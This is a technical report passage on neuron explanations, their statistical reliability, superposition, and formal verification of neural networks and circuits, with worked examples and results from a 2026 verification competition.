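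They counted pixels, but the arithmetic is the same for whole images. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 images, a formula is true for 120, and 80 images are in both groups. Then 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 images are in at least one group, so the score is 80/140 = 0.57. Now suppose adding "AND NOT blue" makes the formula false for 30 of its 120 images, and the neuron fires on only 5 of those 30. The formula is now true for 90 images, and the neuron fires on 75 of them. The score rises to 75/115 = 0.65, even though the formula misses five more of the images the neuron fires on.

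There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They scored each concept on its own, kept the best ten, extended each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, and again kept the best ten. For one neuron, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15 and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16. On average, the best single concept scored 0.059 and the best formula of up to ten concepts scored 0.099.

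The formulas depend heavily on which labels are available. One neuron's explanation was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The common feature in the images was vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for.

Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it may discard a low-scoring partial formula that would have led to it. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed the first search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. For each partial formula, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the score that any extension could reach. If that limit is below a score that some other formula is sure to achieve, the algorithm discards the partial formula and all its extensions. The limit is never too low, so the algorithm never discards the best formula.

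The guarantee covers formulas up to a fixed length, typically three concepts, that add concepts one at a time with AND, OR or AND NOT and never repeat one. The search took 0.08 seconds per neuron with 25 concepts that never overlap, and about 96 minutes per neuron with 1,198 concepts that often overlap.

In the harder setting, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet (three image classifiers). The optimal formulas scored only slightly higher, averaging 0.077 instead of 0.073 on the ResNet neurons where the two differed, but the change in meaning could be larger. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", while the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which doesn't require sinks to be white.

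La Rosa and Gilpin also found formulas with conditions that couldn't be checked against the dataset. For example, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" suggests that a neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset showed a ball pit in a dining room.

The optimal formula is therefore the best one for a particular dataset, list of concepts and type of formula, and it may still describe the neuron badly. A score of 0.077 means that, of the pixels where the neuron is active or the formula is true, fewer than 8% are pixels where both hold.

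### What a sample can guarantee about a label

A score on a dataset is only an estimate of the score on other images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far the two can differ. They define a concept as a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the concept is present. They assume the list of candidate concepts is finite and the test images are independent random draws from one population.

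Consider the simplest score, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree (both present or both absent). Let $\hat{s}$ be this share among $n$ test images and $s$ the share in the whole population. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its true value. For a single concept, it gives

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

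with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points.

Comparing many concepts increases the risk that one of them looks good by luck. To cover a whole list $C$, Yan and colleagues divide the allowed error probability equally among its members, which replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/|C|$. For a million concepts the margin becomes about 3.0 points. It grows slowly because the number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm. The concept with the highest score on the sample is then at most two margins, or about 5.9 points, worse than the best concept in the list, because the sample may overestimate its score by up to one margin and underestimate the best concept's score by up to another.

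Agreement is the easiest score to estimate, but it can be nearly useless. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that fires on 5% of images, together with a common concept and a rare one. The last two rows of this table follow from their settings:

| Share of images | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires and concept is present | 3% | 0.09% |
| Only the neuron fires | 2% | 4.91% |
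| Only the concept is present | 2% | 0.01% |
| Neither | 93% | 94.99% |
| Agreement | 96% | 95.08% |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.018 |

The agreement rates are almost equal, but when the neuron fires, the rare concept is present less than 2% of the time. Agreement is high because the neuron usually doesn't fire and the concept is usually absent.

IoU avoids this problem, but its margin is wider because only images in the union count towards the sample size. For the score of 0.57 above, the union has 140 images, and the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.11. Adding another million images from which both the neuron and the formula are absent would not change the score or the margin.

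Yan and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's label stays the same when the test images change. As the number of images varied between 100 and 50,000, one common method labelled the same neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage". They drew 100 new samples from the original test set, with repetition allowed, and ran the labelling method on each. They collected the most frequent labels until these accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. For a ResNet-50, the most common label appeared in 79% of runs on average with the NetDissect method and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. For another architecture, ConvNeXt, the figure with NetDissect was only 28%.

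A theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this set of labels contains the right one. It assumes that the right concept is in the list and beats every other concept by at least some margin $\Delta$. When agreement is the score, a single run picks the wrong concept with probability at most

$$p = 2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, a lead of 5 points gives $p \approx 0.7\%$. A lead of 3 points gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. The theorem also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same original images, so an unrepresentative test set would skew the results of all of them.

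Even a perfect score on the sample would not prove that the neuron detects the concept. If the neuron and the concept agreed on all 10,000 images, the bound would still allow them to disagree on up to 1.4% of the population. A larger sample lowers this limit but never to zero, and an attacker can search for the exceptions. The bound also doesn't apply to images from a different population. Yan and colleagues mention a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents cloudy lungs but really responds to markings added by a hospital. If the markings always accompany cloudy lungs in the test population, no sample from that population can show which of the two the neuron detects.

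### Rules about what happens when a unit is removed

Labels like these describe when a neuron fires, which need not be when the network uses it. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, instead look for rules that predict when removing a unit changes the model's answer. Their method, MechaRule, works roughly as follows on arithmetic:

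1. A language model compares correct and incorrect answers and proposes properties that might separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A rule-learning program combines these into rules.
2. The method ablates whole groups of units by setting them to their average values. It drops groups with little effect and splits the others until it reaches single units.
3. For each influential unit, it learns a new rule that predicts which answers will change when that unit is ablated.

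The search found 135 influential units in Qwen2-7B, a language model that answered about 72% of the arithmetic prompts correctly. For every correct answer, there was at least one of these units whose ablation alone made the answer wrong. Across three models and two tasks, arithmetic and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce harmful content), 399 of the 1,749 influential units had a rule that scored at least 0.70 on held-out prompts. Only 124 units reached that score when the researchers started with rules learned from scrambled labels, so the initial rules seem to help.

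The score is a correlation for yes-or-no predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If ablating a unit changes 100 out of 1,000 answers, a rule could miss 27 of these changes, wrongly predict changes in 27 other answers, and still score 0.70. The arithmetic prompts use only whole numbers from 0 to 299, so one could check a rule on every such prompt, but most rules that meet this standard would fail an exact check.

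The group search also misses some influential units. Where the researchers could ablate every candidate individually, the search had found 791 of 1,198 influential units, although it found 129 of the 133 strongest with about 2% of the computation. Sovrano and colleagues describe a successful rule as evidence for an interpretable trigger, not as proof that the mechanism has only one symbolic description. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Each coordinate mixes contributions from many neurons in the usual sense.

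*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a cut-off to turn a neuron's activation into a true-or-false statement, then combines such statements into AND/OR rules for each class. To interpret a statement, the method masks words in the input text to find those whose masking switches the statement from true to false. On four small non-text benchmarks, the rules agreed with the original network on 90% to 93% of inputs. A compiled decision diagram, by contrast, matches the network on every input but leaves its variables uninterpreted.

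### Several meanings in one neuron

All these methods work best if each neuron has one meaning. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand, they judged 31% to be polysemantic, with formulas such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to superposition, which occurs because a model has more features to encode than dimensions.

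Four neurons can store six features if each feature activates a different pair:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Piano | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If only one feature is present at a time, neuron 1 computes "dog OR piano OR rain". That formula is exact, but it isn't a concept anybody would want to monitor. A neuron in the next layer can still detect dogs by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. It outputs 1 for a dog and 0 for each of the other five features.

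The scheme fails when features occur together, because their activations add up. A piano and some bread give activations of 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the dog detector fires without a dog. A dog with a clock, a piano with a ship, and rain with bread all give activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1, so no formula over these four neurons can give the right answer about the dog in all three cases.

A network can tolerate such errors if features are rare. If each feature is present independently on 1% of inputs, pianos or rain coincide with bread or ships on only about 0.04% of inputs. The dog detector would therefore look excellent on a large random sample, but a verifier that allowed all combinations would find a counterexample. The claim can still hold on a narrower domain. For example, neuron 1 alone is a perfect dog detector on inputs that contain either a dog or a clock but nothing else.

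Looking only at the strongest examples can hide the problem. If dogs gave neuron 1 an activation of 3 and the other features gave it at most 1, its top examples would all be dogs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found something like this in the language model Gemma 3 4B. Their automated test measured how easily the texts that activate different units can be told apart. Neurons did about as well as units trained to be interpretable when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the full range. The same caution applies to Mu and Andreas's formulas, which describe only the top 0.5% of activations.

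### Neurons or learned features

Some researchers try to prevent superposition by training networks with fewer connections. Many others analyze the units of a second network instead of the original neurons. One such network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. A transcoder is similar, but learns to approximate an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers call the units of both networks features, and hope that each has one meaning. In the example above, the ideal result would have six features, one for each row of the table.

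Learned features are easier to interpret than neurons on standard automated tests. But as Ladner and Althoff noted, learned features have a disadvantage in proofs because they belong to a second network that only approximates the model. A neuron's formula is part of the model itself, so it would be very useful if neurons were interpretable enough to use instead.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that a small group of neurons can often account for a language model's behavior. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top-ranked group, and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb,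 and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of learned features instead of neurons were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, as MechaRule does, which made neurons look much worse. Circuits of these coordinates had to be about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with neurons, while nothing similar happens to the output coordinates.

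They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

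These experiments show that few neurons matter for a particular task, not that each neuron has one meaning. Neuron 1 in the table could be essential to a circuit about dogs and still respond to pianos in other texts. A circuit of 200 neurons is also too large for a person to read easily, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 transcoders for learned features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of one neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such near-copies made up 6% to 37% of the features but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The remaining features were unstable and contributed little to matching how the MLP block responds to small changes in its input. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. This is close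 to the 20,480 we get by counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once for positive activations and once for negative ones.

Discarding learned features altogether would be premature. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best feature and the best neuron. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's top text almost never did. Yet the neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well they separated texts with and without the phrases, so a high score for a rare concept can again be misleading. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons and had no neuron dedicated to the colour. The transcoder had features for red, each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts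 as separate features.

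## How a solver proves a property of a few neurons

A solver works with a network's arithmetic, so it can prove properties of neurons whose meaning nobody has settled. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden ReLU neurons is enough to show how:

$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

When each input is 0 or 1, $y$ is their exclusive or. If both inputs are 0, both neurons output 0, so $y$ is 0. If only one input is 1, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so $y$ is 1. If both are 1, $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1, and their contributions to $y$ cancel, so $y$ is 0. Checking these four cases proves the claim for zeros and ones, but not for the infinitely many inputs in between.

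### Bounding the output

The simplest way to cover all of them is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each value from the ranges of the values before it. The sum $s$ lies between 0 and 2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. Combining the extremes puts $y$ between $0 - 2 = -2$ and $2 - 0 = 2$. These bounds are sound but much too wide. An output of −2 would require $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, so $s$ would have to be both 0 and 2.

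Linear relaxation keeps track of how the values are related by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its input. Since $s$ is never negative, $h_1$ simply equals $s$. The other neuron switches on at $s = 1$, in the middle of the range, and three straight lines enclose it:

$$h_2 \ge 0, \qquad h_2 \ge s - 1, \qquad h_2 \le s/2.$$

The last line connects the neuron's values at the two ends of the range, 0 at $s=0$ and 1 at $s=2$. Substituting it into $y = s - 2h_2$ gives $y \ge 0$. The other two lines give $y \le s$ and $y \le 2 - s$, and adding them gives $2y \le 2$. So $y$ lies between 0 and 1, and both limits are as tight as possible.

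Fast verifiers often use only one lower line per neuron, and a poor choice loosens the bound. Any line $h_2 \ge \alpha(s-1)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid. The resulting upper bound on $y$ is the larger of $2\alpha$ and $2 - 2\alpha$, so slopes of 0 and 1 both give $y \le 2$, while a slope of one half gives $y \le 1$. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, which uses gradient ascent to find good slopes.

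### Splitting into cases

Relaxation is not enough to prove the exact formula $y = 1 - |s - 1|$. At $s = 1$, the three lines allow $h_2$ to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so $y$ could be anything from 0 to 1, but the formula requires 1. Splitting on the sign of $s - 1$ solves the problem:

- If $s \le 1$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = s$, which equals $1 - (1 - s)$.
- If $s \ge 1$, then $h_2 = s - 1$ and $y = 2 - s$, which equals $1 - (s - 1)$.

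Within each case everything is linear, so there is no approximation error left.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier first tries to prove the claim with bounds. If they are too loose, it picks a neuron that could be on or off and computes new bounds for each case, called a branch. It stops working on a branch as soon as the bounds prove the claim there. In α,β-CROWN, the β part builds the conditions from earlier splits into the bounds, and a graphics processor makes the bound calculations fast.

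The difficulty of a proof depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the size of the network. With $k$ undecided neurons, the solver may have to check up to $2^k$ branches, and proving such properties is NP-hard in general. A benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Some verifiers split the inputs instead of the neurons, which works well when there are few inputs. In the example, cutting both input ranges in half gives four boxes. The neuron $h_2$ is always off in one box and always on in another, but it can be on or off in the two boxes that the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ crosses. Smaller boxes reduce the error. A grid of 100 boxes is enough to prove the formula to within 0.1, but no finite grid can prove it exactly with this kind of relaxation.

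The competition's results show roughly how much splitting helps. One benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Several tools that split proved all 139 of its true properties, while a deliberately simple tool that uses relaxation without splitting proved 54.

### Searching for a counterexample

To prove a claim, a user normally gives the solver its negation. For the claim that $y$ never exceeds 1, the query asks for values that satisfy all of these conditions together:

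$$0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1, \quad s = x_1 + x_2, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2, \quad y > 1.$$

Hadad and colleagues describe the last condition as an "unsafe" output specification. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, they are a counterexample to the claim. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no input in the domain violates the claim.

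The proof holds only if the query encodes the property correctly. If somebody mistyped the domain as $0 \le x_1 \le -1$, no input would satisfy it, and the solver would return "unsatisfiable" for any claim. The negation must also cover every way the property can fail. To prove that $y$ equals $1 - |s-1|$, the solver must rule out both larger and smaller values of $y$.

Satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solvers answer such queries by combining a search over true-or-false choices with a method for some branch of mathematics, in this case linear arithmetic. Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou extend the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with trial values and repeatedly repairs any that are out of bounds. Marabou also repairs values that violate a ReLU. If we ask for an output of at least 1.5, the search could go like this:

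1. Ignoring the ReLU for $h_2$, the solver tries $s = 2$, $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 2$.
2. With $s = 2$, the ReLU requires $h_2 = 1$. Making this repair lowers $y$ to 0, which is below 1.5.
3. After further repairs fail, the solver splits on $h_2$. If the neuron is off, $y = s \le 1$. If it is on, $y = 2 - s \le 1$.
4. Both cases contradict $y \ge 1.5$, so the query is unsatisfiable.

NeuralSAT, another SMT-based verifier, also learns from contradictions. If it finds that neurons 3 and 7 cannot both be on, it records this as a logical clause and skips every later branch in which both are on.

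### Claims about hidden neurons

Hidden activations are variables in the query, like the output, so a specification can include them directly. It can bound an activation, for example by requiring $h_2 \le 0.5$ whenever $s \le 1.5$. It can also describe what follows from a neuron's state. For example, if $h_2$ is off, $y$ equals $x_1 + x_2$, so it is at least as large as either input.

Another useful property is non-interference, which means that one component cannot affect another on the domain. Suppose another part of the network reads $y$ only through a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1)$. We have already proved that $y$ never exceeds 1, so this neuron always outputs 0, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot affect that part.

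If no single bound is enough to prove or disprove the property, the query can contain two runs of the network that differ only in one component's activation, and the solver checks whether the other component's activation can differ too. Hadad and colleagues use a related pairing to compare a circuit with its full network. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, supports properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network.

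### Activation patterns as specifications

Specifications about hidden neurons can help define a concept such as "the digit 1". Most verification of image classifiers checks whether the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by a small amount. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) noted in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that the regions this covers are too small to include new images. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the 2021 competition allowed changes of at most 0.05 per pixel, but any two images of the same digit differed by much more than that in at least one pixel.

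They instead defined each region by a neural activation pattern, which lists some of the network's neurons that must be on and others that must be off, and leaves the rest free. To find a pattern for a digit, they ran the training images of that digit through the network. They listed a neuron as "on" if at least 99% of the images activated it, and as "off" if at most 1% did. They then used Marabou to check whether any input could match the pattern and still get a different label.

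They tested this on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. For the digit 1, Marabou proved that the network labels every possible image that follows the pattern as a 1. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 ones in the test set, or 84%. A looser pattern, which listed only neurons that behaved the same way for every training image of a 1, covered 1,124 of the ones in the test set. But Marabou found inputs that followed this looser pattern and got another label, so the same proof was not possible for it.

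An activation pattern also makes the solver's work easier, because neurons whose state it fixes don't need a case split. If a neuron with weighted sum $z$ must be on, the solver replaces its ReLU with $h = z$ and $z \ge 0$. If it must be off, the solver uses $h = 0$ and $z \le 0$.

Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. For some pairs this was obvious, because one pattern required a neuron to be on and the other required it to be off. They used Marabou to prove it for the remaining pairs. The property failed for the looser patterns, and they could construct inputs that followed any two of those patterns at once.

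They call the verified pattern a candidate "machine-checkable definition" of the digit 1. That overstates the result if it means a definition of what people recognise as a 1, since the proof only concerns the label the network gives. Across all ten digits, 24 test images followed the 99% pattern of a digit other than their labelled digit.

Many of the neurons in these patterns are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons from a pattern one at a time and used Marabou to check after each removal whether the pattern still guaranteed the label. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. This took 751 solver calls. A version based on random sampling needed only 33 calls and ended with 532 neurons and 93.0% coverage.

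Each solver call had a limit of five minutes, so a neuron can remain in the smaller pattern just because the solver ran out of time. The method also didn't scale to VGG-19, a large image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers the researchers studied. They could estimate patterns for it but not verify them.

### Softmax, products and normalization

Transformers contain operations that are harder to handle than ReLU. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but many transformer operations are curved everywhere, so splitting only reduces the error of a linear approximation.

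One of these is softmax, which turns attention scores $t_1,\dots,t_K$ into shares that add up to 1:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{t_j}}{e^{t_1} + \dots + e^{t_K}}.$$

Each share depends on every score. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each share lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding each share with a separate interval would allow both to be 0.88 at once, although they must add up to 1. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids this imprecision by expressing all the shares in terms of the same underlying variables.

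Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found an exact solution to part of the problem. Suppose a head averages the values 0, 1 and 2 from three tokens, and each $e^{t_j}$ can be anywhere from 1 to 2. Each share then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, so intervals show only that the average is at least $0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$. Rezazadeh and Davoodi proved that the minimum always occurs when the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores and the others have their lowest. We therefore only need to try every cut-off:

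| Tokens with their highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | $(0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1$ |
| Value 0 | $(0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75$ |
| Values 0 and 1 | $(0 + 2 + 2)/5 = 0.8$ |
| All | $(0 + 2 + 4)/6 = 1$ |

The true minimum is 0.75. With $K$ tokens there are $K + 1$ candidates instead of $2^K$ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

They tested the method on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 image patches as tokens. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, an existing method, CROWN, proved that the answer was stable for 20.3% of correctly classified images. The new bound raised this to 77.8%. For models that distinguish all ten digits, the rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The softmax bound is exact if the scores can vary independently, but in a real model the same pixels affect both the values and all the scores.

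Products of activations are another obstacle, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) emphasises. Attention multiplies activations together to compute the scores, then multiplies the resulting shares by the vectors it copies. For two numbers $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the tightest bounds made of straight pieces are

$$\max(0, u + v - 1) \le uv \le \min(u, v).$$

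The lower bound is the Łukasiewicz AND. When both numbers are 0.5, the product is 0.25 but the bounds are 0 and 0.5. Halving both ranges cuts the widest gap to a quarter of its size, but repeated halving never closes it. The gated neurons in Llama and OLMo also multiply two sums, so they pose the same difficulty as attention.

Many transformers normalize each token's vector by dividing it by a measure of how spread out its entries are, so a change in one entry affects all the others. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark uses batch normalization instead, which is linear because its constants are fixed after training. The benchmark's models are also limited to two or three layers with three attention heads each.

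### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Rounding can affect the verifier as well as the deployed network that Szász and colleagues studied. In the exclusive-or example, the claim $y < 1$ is false, because $y$ reaches exactly 1. If rounding lowered the computed upper bound to 0.9999999, the verifier would wrongly report a proof. Rezazadeh and Davoodi acknowledge that they proved their method sound for exact real numbers but ran most of their experiments in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A verifier can avoid such errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

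Rounding also makes some counterexamples ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small amount. An output of exactly 1 could then count as a counterexample to the true claim that $y$ never exceeds 1, and two tools could get credit for contradictory answers. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute its output with a fixed reference program. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference program rounds too.

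### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from 16 in the 2025 edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks:

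| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified properties of these networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

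A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem. Some of those problems let only a single pixel change, whereas the transformer problems let every pixel change by up to 1/255. The transformer benchmark also excluded the images that a basic method could already verify, so α,β-CROWN would have solved a larger share of an ordinary sample.

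A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer benchmark and received full marks, although it came tenth overall and had ten penalties for incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its transformer results may be right, but the benchmark's designers had excluded images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that an independent program can check, but Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal.

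## Proving that a small circuit reproduces a network's behaviour

Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on some inputs and comparing its output with the full network's. The outputs can match on an input by coincidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a circuit whose output matches the network's at the tested input but is far from it elsewhere. Averaging over many inputs gives better evidence, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs.

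A circuit can match a network on one input and differ from it on a similar one. For example, the exclusive-or network from the previous section computes $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Suppose a circuit keeps $h_1$ and sets $h_2$ to 0, so it outputs $x_1 + x_2$. When $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the circuit and the network both output 1. When $x_1 = 0.65$ and $x_2 = 0.45$, the circuit outputs 1.1 and the network outputs 0.9.

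Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to rule out such failures near chosen inputs. They also use it to find the circuit, by removing components as long as the verifier can prove that the rest still reproduces the network's output.

### Input robustness and patching robustness

Their first requirement is the one given at the start of the report. A circuit $C$ is input-robust if

$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

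where $\alpha$ holds the fixed values for everything outside the circuit. The domain $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$. In the experiments, a neighbourhood contains every image that differs from the chosen one by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05 in the example above, $x_1 + x_2$ can reach 1.1, and the circuit's worst error is 0.2. It is input-robust for a tolerance of 0.2 but not for 0.1.

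The fixed values are a weak point of this definition. Zero may be an activation that a component never has in practice, and an average is only one of many possible choices. Patching robustness therefore keeps the circuit's input fixed and varies the activations outside the circuit:

$$\|f_C(x_j \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z}).$$

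Here $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the set of activations that the components outside the circuit can have when the full network processes an input from $\mathcal{Z}$.

A circuit can meet one requirement but not the other. Around inputs of 0.8 and 0.7, again with $\epsilon = 0.05$, $h_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Setting it to 0 causes an error of at least 0.8, so the circuit that keeps only $h_1$ is far from input-robust. But patching $h_2$ with values between 0.4 and 0.6 causes an error of at most 0.2. The circuit passes this test because $h_2$, although outside the circuit, still has nearly the correct activation. If the neighbourhood is small enough, even an empty circuit passes.

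### Joining the network and the circuit

Both definitions compare two networks, but verifiers normally check one at a time. Bounding the two outputs separately would ignore how they are related, and interval arithmetic has the same weakness.

Hadad and colleagues instead copy the circuit and join the copy to the full network, which they call a siamese encoding. The verifier receives the result as a single network and can express both outputs in terms of the same pixels. The two versions differ in their wiring:

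| | Input robustness | Patching robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Full network receives | Any $z$ in the domain | Any $z$ in the domain |
| Circuit copy receives | The same $z$ | The chosen image $x_j$ |
| Activations outside the circuit | Constants, here 0 | Copied from the full network as it processes $z$ |
| Circuit's output must be close to | $f_G(z)$ | $f_G(x_j)$, computed in advance |

For handwritten digits, the joined network for input robustness has 20 outputs, ten from the full network and ten from the circuit. Each output is a logit, the raw score for one digit. If the image shows a 3, the verifier must prove that the two logits for 3 never differ by more than $\delta$. Hadad and colleagues check both kinds of robustness at once by joining three branches: the circuit, the full network for comparison, and a second full network that supplies the patched activations.

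### Four grades of minimality

The full network always reproduces its own output, so robustness alone is not enough to make a circuit useful. Hadad and colleagues define four ways in which a circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them with the exclusive-or network of six components mentioned in the first section. The components are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0,$$

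where $\oplus$ is exclusive or. Combining all six with $\oplus$ gives $x_2$, because $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also returns $x_2$ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
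| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

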